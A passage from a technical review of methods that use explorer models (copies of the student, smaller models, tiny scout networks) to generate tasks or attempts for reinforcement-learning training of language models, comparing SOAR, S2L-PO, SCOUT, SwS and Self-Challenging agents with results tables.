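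Replacing GPT-4o with a copy of the student on Webshop is a weak test of whether an explorer's strength matters, because GPT-4o was not clearly better at the task than the untrained student, a Qwen model. GPT-4o made more perfect purchases (11.4% against 5.0%) but earned a lower reward (16.5 against 23.2). Perfect purchases account for most of GPT-4o's reward. On the tasks each model did not complete perfectly, GPT-4o averaged about 6 points and the student about 19.

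Crafter is a fairer test because GPT-4o was much better at the game than the untrained student by both measures. Near-parity was reported only for Webshop, which is what one would expect if a stronger explorer helps by getting further into an environment. Even in Crafter, the setup reduced that advantage by starting each exploration with a random but plausible inventory, so a weak player could start with a stone pickaxe it might never have made.

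Still, the swap shows that a model can improve by imitating its own behaviour once it has labelled that behaviour correctly. With Qwen in both roles, the demonstrations, instructions and feedback all came from a model no stronger than the student, while the facts came from the shop and the game.

### Rewarding the explorer for the student's progress

There is no environment in which to check that a mathematics problem makes sense, so an explorer that writes one needs some other guide. Sundaram and colleagues use the student's improvement. Their method, SOAR, is for a student that has stopped learning because it fails every attempt at a set of problems. They ask whether a copy of the student can write easier problems that help it start learning again.

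The researchers first had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, attempt competition problems 128 times each, and kept only the problems it failed every time. This left 719 of 5,000 problems from MATH and 1,428 of 4,768 from HARP, a collection drawn from American competitions. They used half of each set for training and half for testing.

SOAR starts with two copies of this model and runs one training loop inside another. In each step of the outer loop:

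1. The explorer writes four sets of 64 questions, each with its own answer. Its prompt lists broad topics such as algebra and geometry but contains none of the hard problems.
2. In the inner loop, the student trains on one of the sets for ten brief updates by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the explorer's answers as the reference.
3. The trained student attempts 64 of the hard training problems, whose true answers are known. The explorer's reward for the set is the change in accuracy.
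4. The student returns to its earlier weights, and the process repeats for the other sets.

If X is a set of questions, S is the student before training on it, S(X) the student afterwards and Q the sample of hard problems, the reward is

R(X) = accuracy of S(X) on Q − accuracy of S on Q.

Training is noisy, so SOAR trains four separate students on each set and averages their rewards. Every question in a set receives the same reward. SOAR then updates the explorer's weights to make questions like those in the better sets more likely. The update subtracts the average reward of the other sets from each set's reward, much as GRPO compares attempts at the same question.

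SOAR keeps the student's gains only when the explorer has become reliably useful, meaning that its average reward over three steps exceeds one percentage point. SOAR then "promotes" a student trained on the best set and measures later rewards as improvement over this new starting point. The threshold is less than one extra problem solved out of 64, so the signal is faint. In one run on HARP, the explorer's reward rose until the student was promoted, fell because the old kind of question no longer helped, and rose again as the explorer adapted.

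Sundaram and colleagues collected the question sets that had led to promotions, between 128 and 256 questions per run, and trained a fresh student on these and the hard training problems. The scores below are pass@32, the percentage of unseen hard problems that a student solves at least once in 32 attempts. OlympiadBench is a third collection of competition problems, filtered in the same way but not used to train the explorers.

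| What the student trained on | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Hard problems and questions from a difficulty-rewarded explorer | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| Hard problems and SOAR's questions | 18.9 | 12.3 | 10.6 to 12.0 |
| Hard problems and 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| Hard problems and 6,750 human-written MATH problems | 22.0 | 16.2 | 13.1 |

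Compared with training on the hard problems alone, adding SOAR's questions raised scores by 9.3 points on MATH and 4.2 on HARP (the table rounds the scores). Training on the hard MATH problems with four times as many attempts per problem did not close the gap, reaching only 12.4. The student was still weak. Its single-attempt accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 0.5% to 1.7%, and it failed on four out of five problems even with 32 attempts.

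The SOAR scores come from two runs per benchmark in which the student had earned several promotions, which could overstate the method's gains. But Sundaram and colleagues also sampled new questions from all four explorers they had trained for each benchmark. These questions raised students' scores to 19.1 on MATH and 11.2 on HARP, so the gains do not depend on a lucky selection of runs.

### The alternative of rewarding difficulty

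Scoring a set of questions by training a student many times is laborious, so most self-play loops use a shortcut such as the pass rate. Sundaram and colleagues trained three explorers on the pass rate for comparison. A question scored 0 if the student failed all 32 attempts and 1 minus the pass rate otherwise, so the highest-scoring questions were those the student solved only once.

Students trained on questions from one of the three explorers made little or no progress on any of the benchmarks. The other two explorers did better, and some of their question sets were very effective. Three runs are too few to estimate how often such a collapse happens, but a lack of variety in the questions may be the cause. Sundaram and colleagues measured variety with the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct ideas in a set. For 128 questions, it was 34.9 for the untrained model, 32.0 and 34.7 for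 SOAR's explorers on the two benchmarks, and 10.8 for the explorers rewarded for difficulty. These explorers had apparently found a narrow kind of question that earned a high reward and kept producing it. A reward for real progress on varied problems is harder to earn by such repetition.

Many of SOAR's useful questions were poor by ordinary standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded only 32.8% of them as having fully correct solutions and about 64% as well posed, meaning complete and solvable. One explorer generated a question about the roots of x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 and gave the correct answer. Another question was to find "the value of x" in f(x) = (x² + 1)/(x − 1), which is not an equation to solve, and the answer given was 2.

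The explorers rewarded for difficulty answered their own questions correctly far more often, in 55.5% of cases, but their questions helped the student less. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that, for a student that is stuck, a question's structure matters more than whether its answer is correct. The comparison cannot establish this, because the questions with more correct answers were also much less varied. It does show that a copy can help without answering its own questions reliably, although filtering out wrong answers might have helped further.

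### How separate teaching and solving are

Reinforcement learning improved the questions that SOAR's explorer wrote, but the trained explorer was no better than the original model at solving the hard MATH problems itself. The 7B web agent also proposed useful tasks, though it completed hardly any. Together, these results are good evidence that a model can set useful practice for problems it solves poorly.

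On MATH and HARP, the best results from the untrained copy's questions were about level with those from the trained explorers' questions, but on MATH the untrained copy's results varied more from run to run. Training seems mainly to have made good questions more frequent, which fits the idea that the model could already write them.

Skill at solving may still matter for teaching. SOAR's explorer wrote algebra exercises and simple word problems, which were far easier than the competition problems it had failed to solve in 128 attempts, so it did not have to teach anything it did not understand. The experiment shows that writing easy problems for a student does not require the ability to solve hard ones, but a model that understood the hard ones might choose better steps towards them.

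Sundaram and colleagues used the 3B model in all their experiments and never tested a larger explorer. In the closest comparison, by Sun and colleagues, a trained copy of the student wrote questions about as useful as those of a stronger model, but the stronger model was no larger than the student.

SOAR also gives reason to doubt that a small explorer saves computing. Each update of the explorer requires 16 brief training runs of the student, four on each of four question sets. A full run took 32 processors between 48 and 60 hours, or 64 to 80 processor-days, and produced at most 256 questions. If a large model could write equally good questions from a prompt alone, using it would take far less computing. For students working towards the MATH problems, 128 randomly chosen human-written problems did slightly better than SOAR's questions and required no search. SOAR makes most sense where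 no suitable easier problems exist, or where nobody knows which ones would help.

### Copies that learn to behave differently

A copy of the student can learn to behave differently from the student. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) start one or more explorers from the student's weights, then reward them for finding unusual solutions. The explorers look for new ways to solve existing problems and do not write new ones. The student learns from their successful attempts, so the explorers are also the answer source.

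The obvious alternative is to reward the student itself for novelty. Punjwani and Goldblum argue that this is risky because a mathematics reward measures only a small part of what a model knows. A model could forget much of its general knowledge while pursuing strange solutions without any drop in its reward. The same damage to a separate explorer would be harmless, since nobody will use the explorer for anything else.

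An explorer's reward for an attempt is

r = c + λ × n + p,

where c is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, n measures novelty and is zero for wrong answers, λ sets the weight of novelty, and p is a penalty between −1 and 0 for running too long. Because only correct attempts earn the bonus, a strange but wrong solution never scores higher than a correct one. When Punjwani and Goldblum gave the bonus to all attempts, training became unstable, since the explorer could raise its reward by writing novel nonsense.

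They measure novelty with random network distillation. One small network has random weights that never change. A second learns to predict the first one's output from the language model's internal activity during a solution. Its error is small for kinds of solution it has often trained on and large for unfamiliar ones, so the error serves as the novelty score.

A filter then keeps only the explorers' attempts that reach a correct answer, end properly within the length limit and contain no repetitive loops. Only the shortest remaining solution to each problem is kept, up to 500 solutions per round. The student learns to imitate these solutions, then trains with reinforcement learning without a novelty bonus. In the full method, the next round's explorers and student both start from the resulting student.

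The table gives the accuracy of single attempts, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. Standard reinforcement learning here means DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 61.1 | 28.0 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 45.6 | 62.6 | 29.6 |
| The same, with a novelty bonus for the student | 45.1 | 62.2 | 29.2 |
| The same without the bonus, for four times as long | 47.3 | 63.6 | 30.9 |
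| Separate explorer, one round | 48.9 | 64.7 | 32.2 |
| Separate explorers, several rounds | 51.8 | 66.5 | 34.8 |

Except for the longer run, all trained models used the same total number of reinforcement-learning updates, split between explorers and student where there were both. The improvement was larger when the students had many attempts. With 64 attempts per problem, the full method solved 83.0%, 87.6% and 72.6% of problems, compared with 74.6%, 81.1% and 60.1% for standard reinforcement learning. The students had apparently learned to solve more kinds of problem, as well as becoming more consistent at those they could already solve.

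Adding the novelty bonus directly to the student's reward made the student worse than the untrained model on tests of general abilities, including knowledge, logic and following instructions. The drops were modest, but Punjwani and Goldblum speculate that they would grow in larger training runs. Students trained with separate explorers avoided this loss.

A copy's discoveries seem to help the student only if they are filtered and the student then practices on its own. On the 2024 AIME, the smallest model scored 50.1% with standard reinforcement learning and 52.8% with one round of the full procedure. Leaving out either the filter or the later practice lowered the score to 49.8%. Pooling correct solutions from three explorers was better than using one explorer only when the filter selected among them.

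A moderate novelty bonus for the explorer worked best. On AIME problems, the untrained 1.7B model gave an average of 8.9 different final answers to each problem across its attempts. With a very strong bonus, the explorer gave 23.6, but the student that learned from it gave only 7.9, fewer than before training.

### Whether a copy shares the student's blind spots

The main objection to using a copy is that it has the same gaps in knowledge as the student. If the student has never learned a technique, the copy will not set exercises on it or detect that such exercises are missing. A self-play loop could then keep producing tasks that the student can learn from without ever addressing its real weakness.

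The objection is weaker when a model has some relevant knowledge but seldom uses it. The novelty-seeking explorers started with the same weights as their students, but their reward made them use approaches the students rarely tried, and they found solutions worth learning from. SOAR also helped students with problems on which direct practice had achieved almost nothing, even though the explorer and student began as the same model.

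Feedback from outside the model can also reveal a gap. An agent that wrongly believes Crafter has torches will not find any, so it will not label a demonstration as placing one. In SOAR, an explorer that kept writing exercises on the wrong topics would produce no improvement on the hard problems and would receive no reward. The explorer's questions also helped on OlympiadBench, where they raised pass@32 from 6.9 to 10.6 when the explorer had trained for MATH and to 12.0 when it had trained for HARP. This suggests that the reward did not just teach the explorer tricks that help with one benchmark.

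However, outside feedback can only select among the questions that the explorer can write. A reward can make a rare question common, but only if the model writes it at least once. SOAR's trained explorers kept about the same variety as the original model and did not exceed it.

Students sometimes did better with human-written problems than with the copy's questions. Adding the 6,750 MATH problems brought students to 16.2 on HARP, against 12.3 with SOAR's questions, and adding a random 128 of them brought students to 14.6 on OlympiadBench, above either set of SOAR's questions. The MATH problems may have covered techniques that the copy's questions missed. They also came with correct answers, while most of the copy's answers were wrong, so either could explain the difference. But human-written problems were not always better. On HARP, 128 of the benchmark's own problems brought students to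 only 8.7, well below the 12.3 with SOAR's questions.

If the student lacks a technique altogether, a copy of it has to get the knowledge from documents, an environment, human-written problems or a larger model. A larger explorer would be most valuable in this case, if it knows the technique and can break it into exercises that the student can follow. One could test this by running SOAR twice with the same student and hard problems, once with a copy as the explorer and once with a larger model, and counting the problems that the student learns to solve only with the larger model.

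## The case for an explorer smaller than the student

The developer of the strongest available model has no larger model to use as the explorer, but it usually has several smaller ones. The argument for using one of these is that exploring means trying many different things, and a small model can try more of them with the same amount of compute. Its attempts may also be more varied than the student's. Most of them will fail, but this does little harm if a program can pick out the successes.

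This argument is about attempts at existing tasks. It doesn't follow that a small model can write good tasks, and in most experiments with small explorers, the small model doesn't write any.

### Mixing a small model's attempts with the student's

*Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) starts from an odd pattern in the Qwen3 models. On AIME problems, the 8B model beats the 4B model when each gets one attempt per problem. With 32 or more attempts, the 4B model solves more of the problems at least once, and with about 200 it can overtake the 14B model too.

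Their method, S2L-PO (Small-to-Large Policy Optimization), changes only where GRPO gets its attempts:

1. For each question, a small model with fixed weights writes some of the attempts in the group, and the student writes the rest.
2. GRPO treats the attempts as a single group, so the student learns from the small model's as well as its own.
3. The small model's share of the group falls in a straight line from 100% to zero over the first half of training. At step i of a mixed phase lasting T steps, the share is 1 − (i − 1)/(T − 1). The second half is ordinary GRPO.

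The table shows the accuracy of single attempts after training. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Student | Explorer | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 15.0 | 12.1 | 57.3 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 23.8 | 22.5 | 61.5 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 18.0 | 12.9 | 58.7 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 24.4 | 14.6 | 62.7 | 21.9 |
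| InternLM2.5-7B | None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18.6 | 2.2 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | InternLM2.5-1.8B | 4.6 | 3.5 | 22.6 | 3.4 |

The gradual hand-over matters. When the small model made all the attempts, the student improved faster than with GRPO at first, then stalled and got worse. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the growing difference between a student that keeps changing and an explorer that does not. An abrupt switch or a shorter transition also gave worse results. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026), which trains a strong model alongside a weak one, likewise found a fixed partner less useful. Final accuracy on MATH-500 was 63.2% with a fixed partner and 68.8% with one produced along the same training path, though there was almost no difference on GSM8K.

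Xu and colleagues say that S2L-PO saves computing but do not give a figure. The schedule implies that the small model writes about a quarter of all attempts. If the computing per attempt is proportional to model size, replacing a quarter of an 8B model's attempts with a 1.7B model's saves about 20% of the computing used for sampling, but none of the computing used to update the student. The saving grows if several students train on the same stored attempts, which is possible because the explorer never changes.

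### How useful the variety is

Developers usually get more varied attempts by raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. Xu and colleagues argue that this damages long solutions because it adds fresh randomness at every token. If this randomness diverts the model from its preferred path with probability p at each token, the chance that it is still on that path after t tokens is at most (1 − p)ᵗ. If p is 1%, the chance is under 1% after 500 tokens. A small model's differences from a large one are the same at every token, so its solutions can be unusual but still coherent. In their comparison, raising the temperature to 1.5 made training unstable and gave lower accuracy than S2L-PO.

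Four Qwen3 models each attempted every AIME 2024 problem 64 times. The variety of their attempts was measured by how much the texts overlapped, how many edits would turn one into another, and what share of the final answers were distinct. Smaller models' attempts were more varied on all three measures. The share of distinct answers was 57.6% for the 1.7B model, 52.3% for 4B, 49.2% for 8B and 47.6% for 14B.

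The last measure is a poor guide to useful variety, because a model that makes more mistakes will usually give more different answers. This tendency also casts some doubt on the original pattern. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 200 random guesses would include the right one about 18% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but some of the small models' late successes may be luck, in which case GRPO would reward faulty reasoning that happened to end in the right number.

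A second experiment is more persuasive. Xu and colleagues filtered the 1.7B model's attempts until they were no more varied than the 8B model's, and the gain disappeared. The student scored 14.7% on AIME 2024 and 12.0% on AIME 2025, about the same as with ordinary GRPO. So merely mixing in another model's attempts doesn't help. However, the filter may also have removed many correct attempts, since correct solutions are unusual on problems that a model nearly always gets wrong.

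The baseline is a bigger worry, because the 8B runs probably stopped well short of what the model could learn. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the 1.7B base model from the same Qwen3 series, and it scored 68.2% on MATH-500. Xu and colleagues' 8B student scored lower than that, with or without the small explorer. The two projects used different training problems and test settings, but an 8B model should not normally do worse than a 1.7B one. If the 8B runs did stop short, S2L-PO may mainly speed up early training, and the claim that it also raises final performance needs testing against a stronger baseline.

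### A tiny network that learns the environment first

An explorer can be far smaller than any language model. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses "scouts", networks with about 10,000 parameters. A scout has no language ability and learns a game from scratch by trial and error on an ordinary processor. It can play far more games than a language model that has to generate text for every move.

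The method, SCOUT, has three stages. First, the scout trains with standard reinforcement learning until it stops improving. It then plays 4,000 games, and a program turns the record of each into a dialogue that alternates descriptions of the position with the player's moves. The student, a language model, learns to reproduce the moves. Finally, the student plays the game itself and trains with reinforcement learning. The dialogues leave the space for the player's reasoning blank, and the student begins to fill it in only during this last stage.

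The six environments were a two-armed bandit (a choice between two slot machines with different odds), the sliding-tile game 2048, a walk across a frozen lake with holes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a Rubik's Cube and Sudoku. Some came in several difficulty levels. The scores in the table are success rates, but the average also includes a score for 2048, which is the highest tile reached divided by 2,048.

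| Player | Average | Sudoku | Cube, three turns | Sokoban, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning only | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Scout | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after imitating scouts | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B after all three stages | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, for comparison | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.16 | 0.59 |

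The student could learn from a scout that was far from expert. In one test, the scouts received only a tenth of the full training and solved 55% of Sudokus and 34% of cubes. The student still reached 98% on Sudoku. On the cube it reached 60%, well above its scout but below the 90% it reached with a fully trained one.

On the cube, the whole process took 9.6 hours of GPU time, plus ten minutes on CPUs for the scout, compared with 24 hours of GPU time for reinforcement learning alone. Both students went through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, but the one that had imitated a scout wrote much shorter replies, which cut the time for those steps from three hours to one.

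SCOUT depends on a simplified version of each environment. The scout receives the position as a list of numbers, picks from a short list of moves, and gets feedback on how well it is doing. The Sudoku grid is only four by four, and the cube is two by two and at most three turns from being solved. Scouts can also learn from pictures. On an image version of Sokoban, the student's success rate was 95% with a scout and 57% with reinforcement learning alone, though the game still has a small grid and few possible moves. A code repository or an online shop has no such compact description, and a network that can't read would make little progress in either.

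### A weaker model as the source of answers

A developer with no larger model also lacks a stronger source of answers. *SwS* tests a weaker teacher, drawing on earlier work on weak-to-strong generalization. According to *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that a strong language model trained on a weaker model's outputs can outperform the weaker model.

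*SwS* begins with a round of reinforcement learning to identify the problems the student fails to learn, meaning those on which its accuracy never reached 50% and fell over time. Llama-3.3-70B extracts the concepts behind these problems, such as the properties of equilateral triangles, and combines them into new problems. A separate model supplies the answers. When that model was capable, training on 40,000 of the new problems raised the average score of a 7B student by 10.0 points and that of a 32B student by 7.7, compared with training for longer on the original problems.

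In the weak-teacher test, where the 7B mathematics model supplies the answers, two filters guard against its mistakes:

1. The teacher answers each problem several times. The problem stays only if the most common answer makes up at least half of the total.
2. The student attempts the problem several times. The problem stays only if between 25% and 75% of its answers match the teacher's.

The second filter was meant to select problems of suitable difficulty, but it also catches the teacher's wrong answers. A problem has many possible wrong answers, so the student seldom reaches the same one as the teacher. When the student regularly reaches the teacher's answer, that answer is probably right. *SwS* tested this on MATH-500, where the true answers are known. Applying only the 25% lower limit raised the share of correct labels from 80.6% to 97.5%.

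The filters also discard good problems. Of the 500, 56 failed the first filter and another 37 failed the second. The published percentages imply that the teacher had answered about 22 of those 37 correctly, so the second filter removed more right answers than wrong ones. The teacher could solve those 22 problems reliably and the student could not, so they are where a teacher can help most. In one example, the teacher correctly calculates that 99² + 99 + 1 is 9,901, while the student treats the expression as (99 + 1)² and answers 10,000. If the student made that mistake nearly every time, the filter would drop the problem, but it would keep a problem that both models tend to get wrong in the same way.

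The student improved in all seven MATH categories, but the teacher was not really weaker. Before the extra training, the teacher scored higher than the student in six of the seven, and lower only in geometry and on the much harder AIME problems. The student's three largest gains, of 9 to 11 points, were in precalculus, counting and probability, and number theory, where the teacher's lead was greatest, while in geometry it gained 0.7 points. The student evidently learned most where the teacher was stronger, so the test is not much evidence that a student can learn from a model that is worse at everything.

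### Supplying attempts and writing tasks

The small models in these experiments supplied attempts or answers. In S2L-PO the questions came from an existing dataset, in SCOUT the games generated the puzzles, and in SwS a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the problems.

The case for a small explorer is stronger when it attempts tasks than when it sets them. When the right answer is known, checking an attempt takes almost no computing, and GRPO can use the failures in a group as well as the successes. A developer can therefore work with an explorer that is usually wrong. A bad task does more damage than a failed attempt, because the judge rewards the wrong attempts if the question is ambiguous or the reference answer is wrong. Finding such tasks often takes a model at least as good as the student. A small model's speed and variety matter less when someone has to inspect every task it produces.

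*SwS* tested a version of its method without a larger model, in which a 14B student ran the entire process itself, including writing and checking the problems. The student's average score rose by 1.2 points, but its accuracy on the two AIME sets, measured over 32 attempts per problem, fell by 1.8 and 4.5 points. It solved almost half of its own problems on every attempt, which suggests that it made them too easy. A model smaller than the student would probably have more trouble writing problems of the right difficulty, though a developer could train it to do so, as SOAR trained its 3B explorer. The closest evidence in favour of a smaller model comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested a 1.7B coach, but that coach did not write any problems.

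### Whether more sampling would find the same things

A language model gives almost every text some probability, so a student that sampled for long enough would eventually produce any solution an explorer could. The explorer's practical advantage would be finding that solution with less compute. A fair test compares the explorer with the student sampling on its own, using the same compute budget and sensible settings.

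*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) retests an earlier method in which one model suggests ideas for solving a problem and another, the solver, tries them out. The original comparison had restricted the solver's sampling so that it produced little variety. With ordinary settings, the method's advantage disappeared. Suggestions made the solver slightly worse in 24 of 25 combinations of model sizes.

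An improved version of the method trained a 7B model to suggest ideas to a 32B solver. For each problem, the 7B model lists up to ten ideas, and the solver divides 128 attempts among them. The 7B model's reward is the solver's success rate with the best idea on the list. The test set contained 1,000 problems, each of which the solver had failed to solve in 128 earlier attempts.

| Source of ideas | Problems solved at least once in 128 new attempts |
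|---|---|
| None | 19.0% |
| Ten general hints, the same for every problem | 22.6% |
| Ideas written for a different problem | 23.9% |
| Untrained 7B model | 28.9% |
| Untrained 32B model | 33.8% |
| Trained 7B model | 39.2% |

More sampling solved 19% of these supposedly impossible problems, so a problem can still be solvable after 128 failed attempts. But the 7B model's ideas doubled the share solved. With its ideas, 64 attempts solved 29.6% of the problems, more than 128 attempts did without them. The ideas also raised the share solved by Llama-3.3-70B, which played no part in the training, from 26.2% to 34.3%. These results are the clearest evidence that a small explorer can find things that its larger partner would need much more sampling to find. However, the untrained 32B model gave better ideas than the untrained 7B model, so being small was not an advantage in itself. Labiad and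 colleagues did not train the solver on the solutions it found, so it is still unknown whether a student would learn from them.

Two other experiments did train the student, but the weaker model was no smaller. In *It Takes 8 Tokens*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) let a 4B Qwen student write the first 50 tokens of a solution, had a weaker 4B Gemma model add the next eight, and let the student finish. On problems the student had failed four times, eight attempts with these insertions solved 23.2%, compared with 18.1% for eight ordinary attempts. Reinforcement learning on the inserted tokens brought the student to 64.2% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 62.3% for GRPO with the same amount of sampling. Zhang and colleagues had a strong and a weak version of Qwen3-4B share their attempts. The strong version averaged 81.8%, compared with 79.9% when it trained on twice as many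 attempts of its own. Pooling the attempts without correcting for the differences between the models lowered its average to 69.1%. In both experiments the benefit seems to come from using a different model, and a smaller model may just be a convenient source of that difference.

SCOUT's advantage depends on the student. With reinforcement learning alone, the 3B student reached only 6% on Sudoku, while a 7B student reached 74%. The larger student could therefore learn without a scout most of what the smaller one needed a scout to learn. But on the cube, the 7B student reached only 11% without a scout and 93% with one.

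Training with a small explorer can still take a lot of compute. The 32B solver made 1,024 attempts at every problem to score the 7B model's ideas, and running and judging the solver took about 94% of the training time. Two other methods avoid this by keeping the large model out of the trial and error. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a 1.5B model, then trains a 7B student to shift its predictions in the same direction. The transfer took about four hours on eight processors and gave better results than applying reinforcement learning directly to the 7B model. *Allspark* (2026) trains a weak teacher with attempts from small models only. The teacher and a stronger model, whose weights never change, then take turns writing out the reasoning. These methods would suit a developer whose student is already the largest model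 available, but nobody has published a test at that scale. The largest student trained with a smaller explorer in any of these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and much larger models were available to teach it.

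## Whether the gain comes from the questions or from the answers

A large model can help train a small one by writing better questions or by giving better answers, whoever wrote the questions. Only the first is a reason to use it as the explorer. If most of the gain comes from the answers, a developer can have a copy of the student write the questions and use the large model only to answer them. The choice of explorer matters if the gain comes from the questions, even when answers are easy to get.

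Socratic-Zero and several other loops changed the questions and the answers together, so their gains could have come from either. A cleaner experiment would combine weak and strong question writers with weak and strong answer sources and train a student on each of the four combinations. Nobody has published exactly that, but several studies hold either the questions or the answers fixed.

### The same explorer with two sources of attempts

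Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) come closest to answering this question in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to use software tools in four environments. In Calculation, the agent combines functions to decode a message or price a trip. In Web Browsing, it looks for facts on a set of artificial web pages. In Retail and Airline, it serves a simulated customer and changes records in a database.

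The explorer is a copy of the untrained student, and its weights stay fixed. It first calls the tools to see what the environment contains, such as the orders a customer has placed. It then writes a task in four parts, and all except the instruction are code:

1. The instruction says what the customer wants, for example to exchange a steel water bottle for a glass one and cancel another order.
2. The verification function looks up both orders afterwards and returns success only if the right changes are there.
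3. The example solution makes those changes.
4. Three failure cases come close but should not pass, such as the same exchange with the wrong replacement item.

A program then resets the environment and tests the task. It accepts the task only if all the code runs, the example solution passes the verification function and every failure case fails it. Otherwise, it returns the error message to the explorer, which can revise the task.

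For comparison, the same 8B model wrote simpler tasks using the Proposer-Agent-Evaluator method. Its input was only the tool documentation and the opening screen, and it wrote an instruction with no code to check the result. Zhou and colleagues collected attempts at each kind of task from the 8B student itself and, separately, from Llama-3.1-70B. Each setting had 800 tasks and 12,000 attempts. The table gives the student's average success rate on the benchmarks' own tasks, which it had not trained on. The untrained student scored 12.0% and the 70B model 41.3%.

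| Tasks written by the 8B model | Student learns from its own attempts | Student learns from the 70B model's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 12.9 | 30.1 |
| Explored and checked | 23.5 | 32.2 |

Better tasks added 10.6 points when the student learned from its own attempts, but only 2.1 when it learned from the 70B model's. Switching to the 70B model's attempts added 17.2 points on simple tasks and 8.7 on the better ones. So the answers made the largest difference, and good tasks mattered most when no stronger model was available. A plausible reason is that a vague or impossible task gives the student a misleading reward for its own attempt, while a 70B model's attempt at the same task still shows competent use of the tools.

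But the averages depend heavily on Web Browsing. With the student's own attempts, better tasks added 30.9 points there and only three or four in each of the other environments. Without Web Browsing, the average gain falls from 10.6 points to 3.9 with the student's own attempts, and from 2.1 to 1.4 with the 70B model's. But in Retail, better tasks added less with the student's own attempts (3.2 points) than with the 70B model's (5.2).

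The two columns also differ in which attempts the student imitated. It learned from only the successful attempts of its own, but from all of the 70B model's attempts, including failures. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the 70B model's successful attempts at the better tasks, the student's score fell from 32.2 to 27.8. This halved the 70B model's advantage over the student's own attempts, from 8.7 points to 4.3, although the student also had fewer examples to learn from.

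In the first column, the judge also changed. The 8B model itself judged whether the student had succeeded at the simple tasks, while the verification function checked the better tasks. Some of the 10.6 points may therefore come from more accurate judging. The second column involved no judge because the student imitated every attempt.

Another result from Calculation suggests that a better training method can replace the larger model. Imitating its own successes took the student from 20.3% to 31.8%. Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts at the same tasks took it to 43.2%, the same score it reached by imitating the 70B model. Reinforcement learning was less stable, however, and one GRPO run that had not been tuned carefully collapsed to 0%.

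The 8B model wrote the tasks in every setting, so a small explorer was good enough to produce a gain. No student trained on tasks from a 70B model, so the experiment cannot show how much a 70B explorer would have added.

### The tasks that survive checking

Writing tasks in this format is hard for an 8B model. In Retail, 47.7% of the tasks it wrote had a verification function that ran, only 9.5% also had an example solution that passed, and 5.2% met every condition. Producing the Retail tasks took 32 hours on eight processors, longer than collecting the student's attempts (24 hours) or training on them (3 hours). A larger explorer would need more compute per task, but it might offset some of that by producing fewer invalid tasks.

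To find out what each check achieved, one of the researchers read 50 of the student's attempts at tasks from each version of the method. With simple tasks, many attempts failed because the task was ambiguous or impossible, such as returning an order that did not exist. Requiring a verification function helped only slightly. Requiring a working example solution removed many of the impossible tasks, but lenient verification functions became more common among the tasks that remained, because a function that accepts almost anything also accepts the example solution. In some cases the function reported success when the agent had done nothing. Adding failure cases eliminated these false successes in the attempts the researcher read.

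Many impossible tasks remained even after all the checks, usually because the instruction left something out. For example, a request to return "one of my latest orders" does not specify which one. The example solution passes because the explorer had already chosen an order, but the student has to guess which one.

The checks may also favour a larger explorer in a way that could not be seen in the students' scores. Zhou and colleagues measured the difficulty of Retail tasks by the length of the example solution. After filtering, the 8B model's tasks were noticeably more alike on this measure, while a 70B model's tasks kept roughly the same spread. Perhaps the 8B model makes mistakes on tasks with unusually long or short solutions, so the filter removes them. It is unknown whether the wider spread would help a student.

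Task variety seems to matter in general. In Calculation, collecting more attempts per task slightly lowered the student's test score with 200 tasks, barely raised it with 400, and raised it steadily with 800. A set of 800 tasks grown from examples that the researchers wrote by hand to resemble the test also gave better results than the explorer's 800. The student made the attempts in both comparisons, so the differences came from the tasks.

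### Changing the questions while one model answers them

In *QueST* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a 14B explorer writes competition-style programming problems, a 235B model answers them, and an 8B student learns from the answers. The explorer is therefore larger than the student but much smaller than the model that writes the answers.

The method starts from about 25,000 human-written programming problems. A model lists the concepts in each one, such as prime factorization, and a program links concepts that occur together. Following these links, with a preference for those found in hard problems, produces a combination of concepts that the explorer turns into a new problem.

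Training teaches the explorer to write harder problems. It writes eight from the same prompt, and GPT-4o attempts each of them several times. A program runs GPT-4o's solutions on a set of test inputs and calculates

difficulty = 1 − average share of solutions that give the most common output.

If six of eight solutions agree on every input, the difficulty is 0.25. The explorer then learns to reproduce the hardest of its eight problems.

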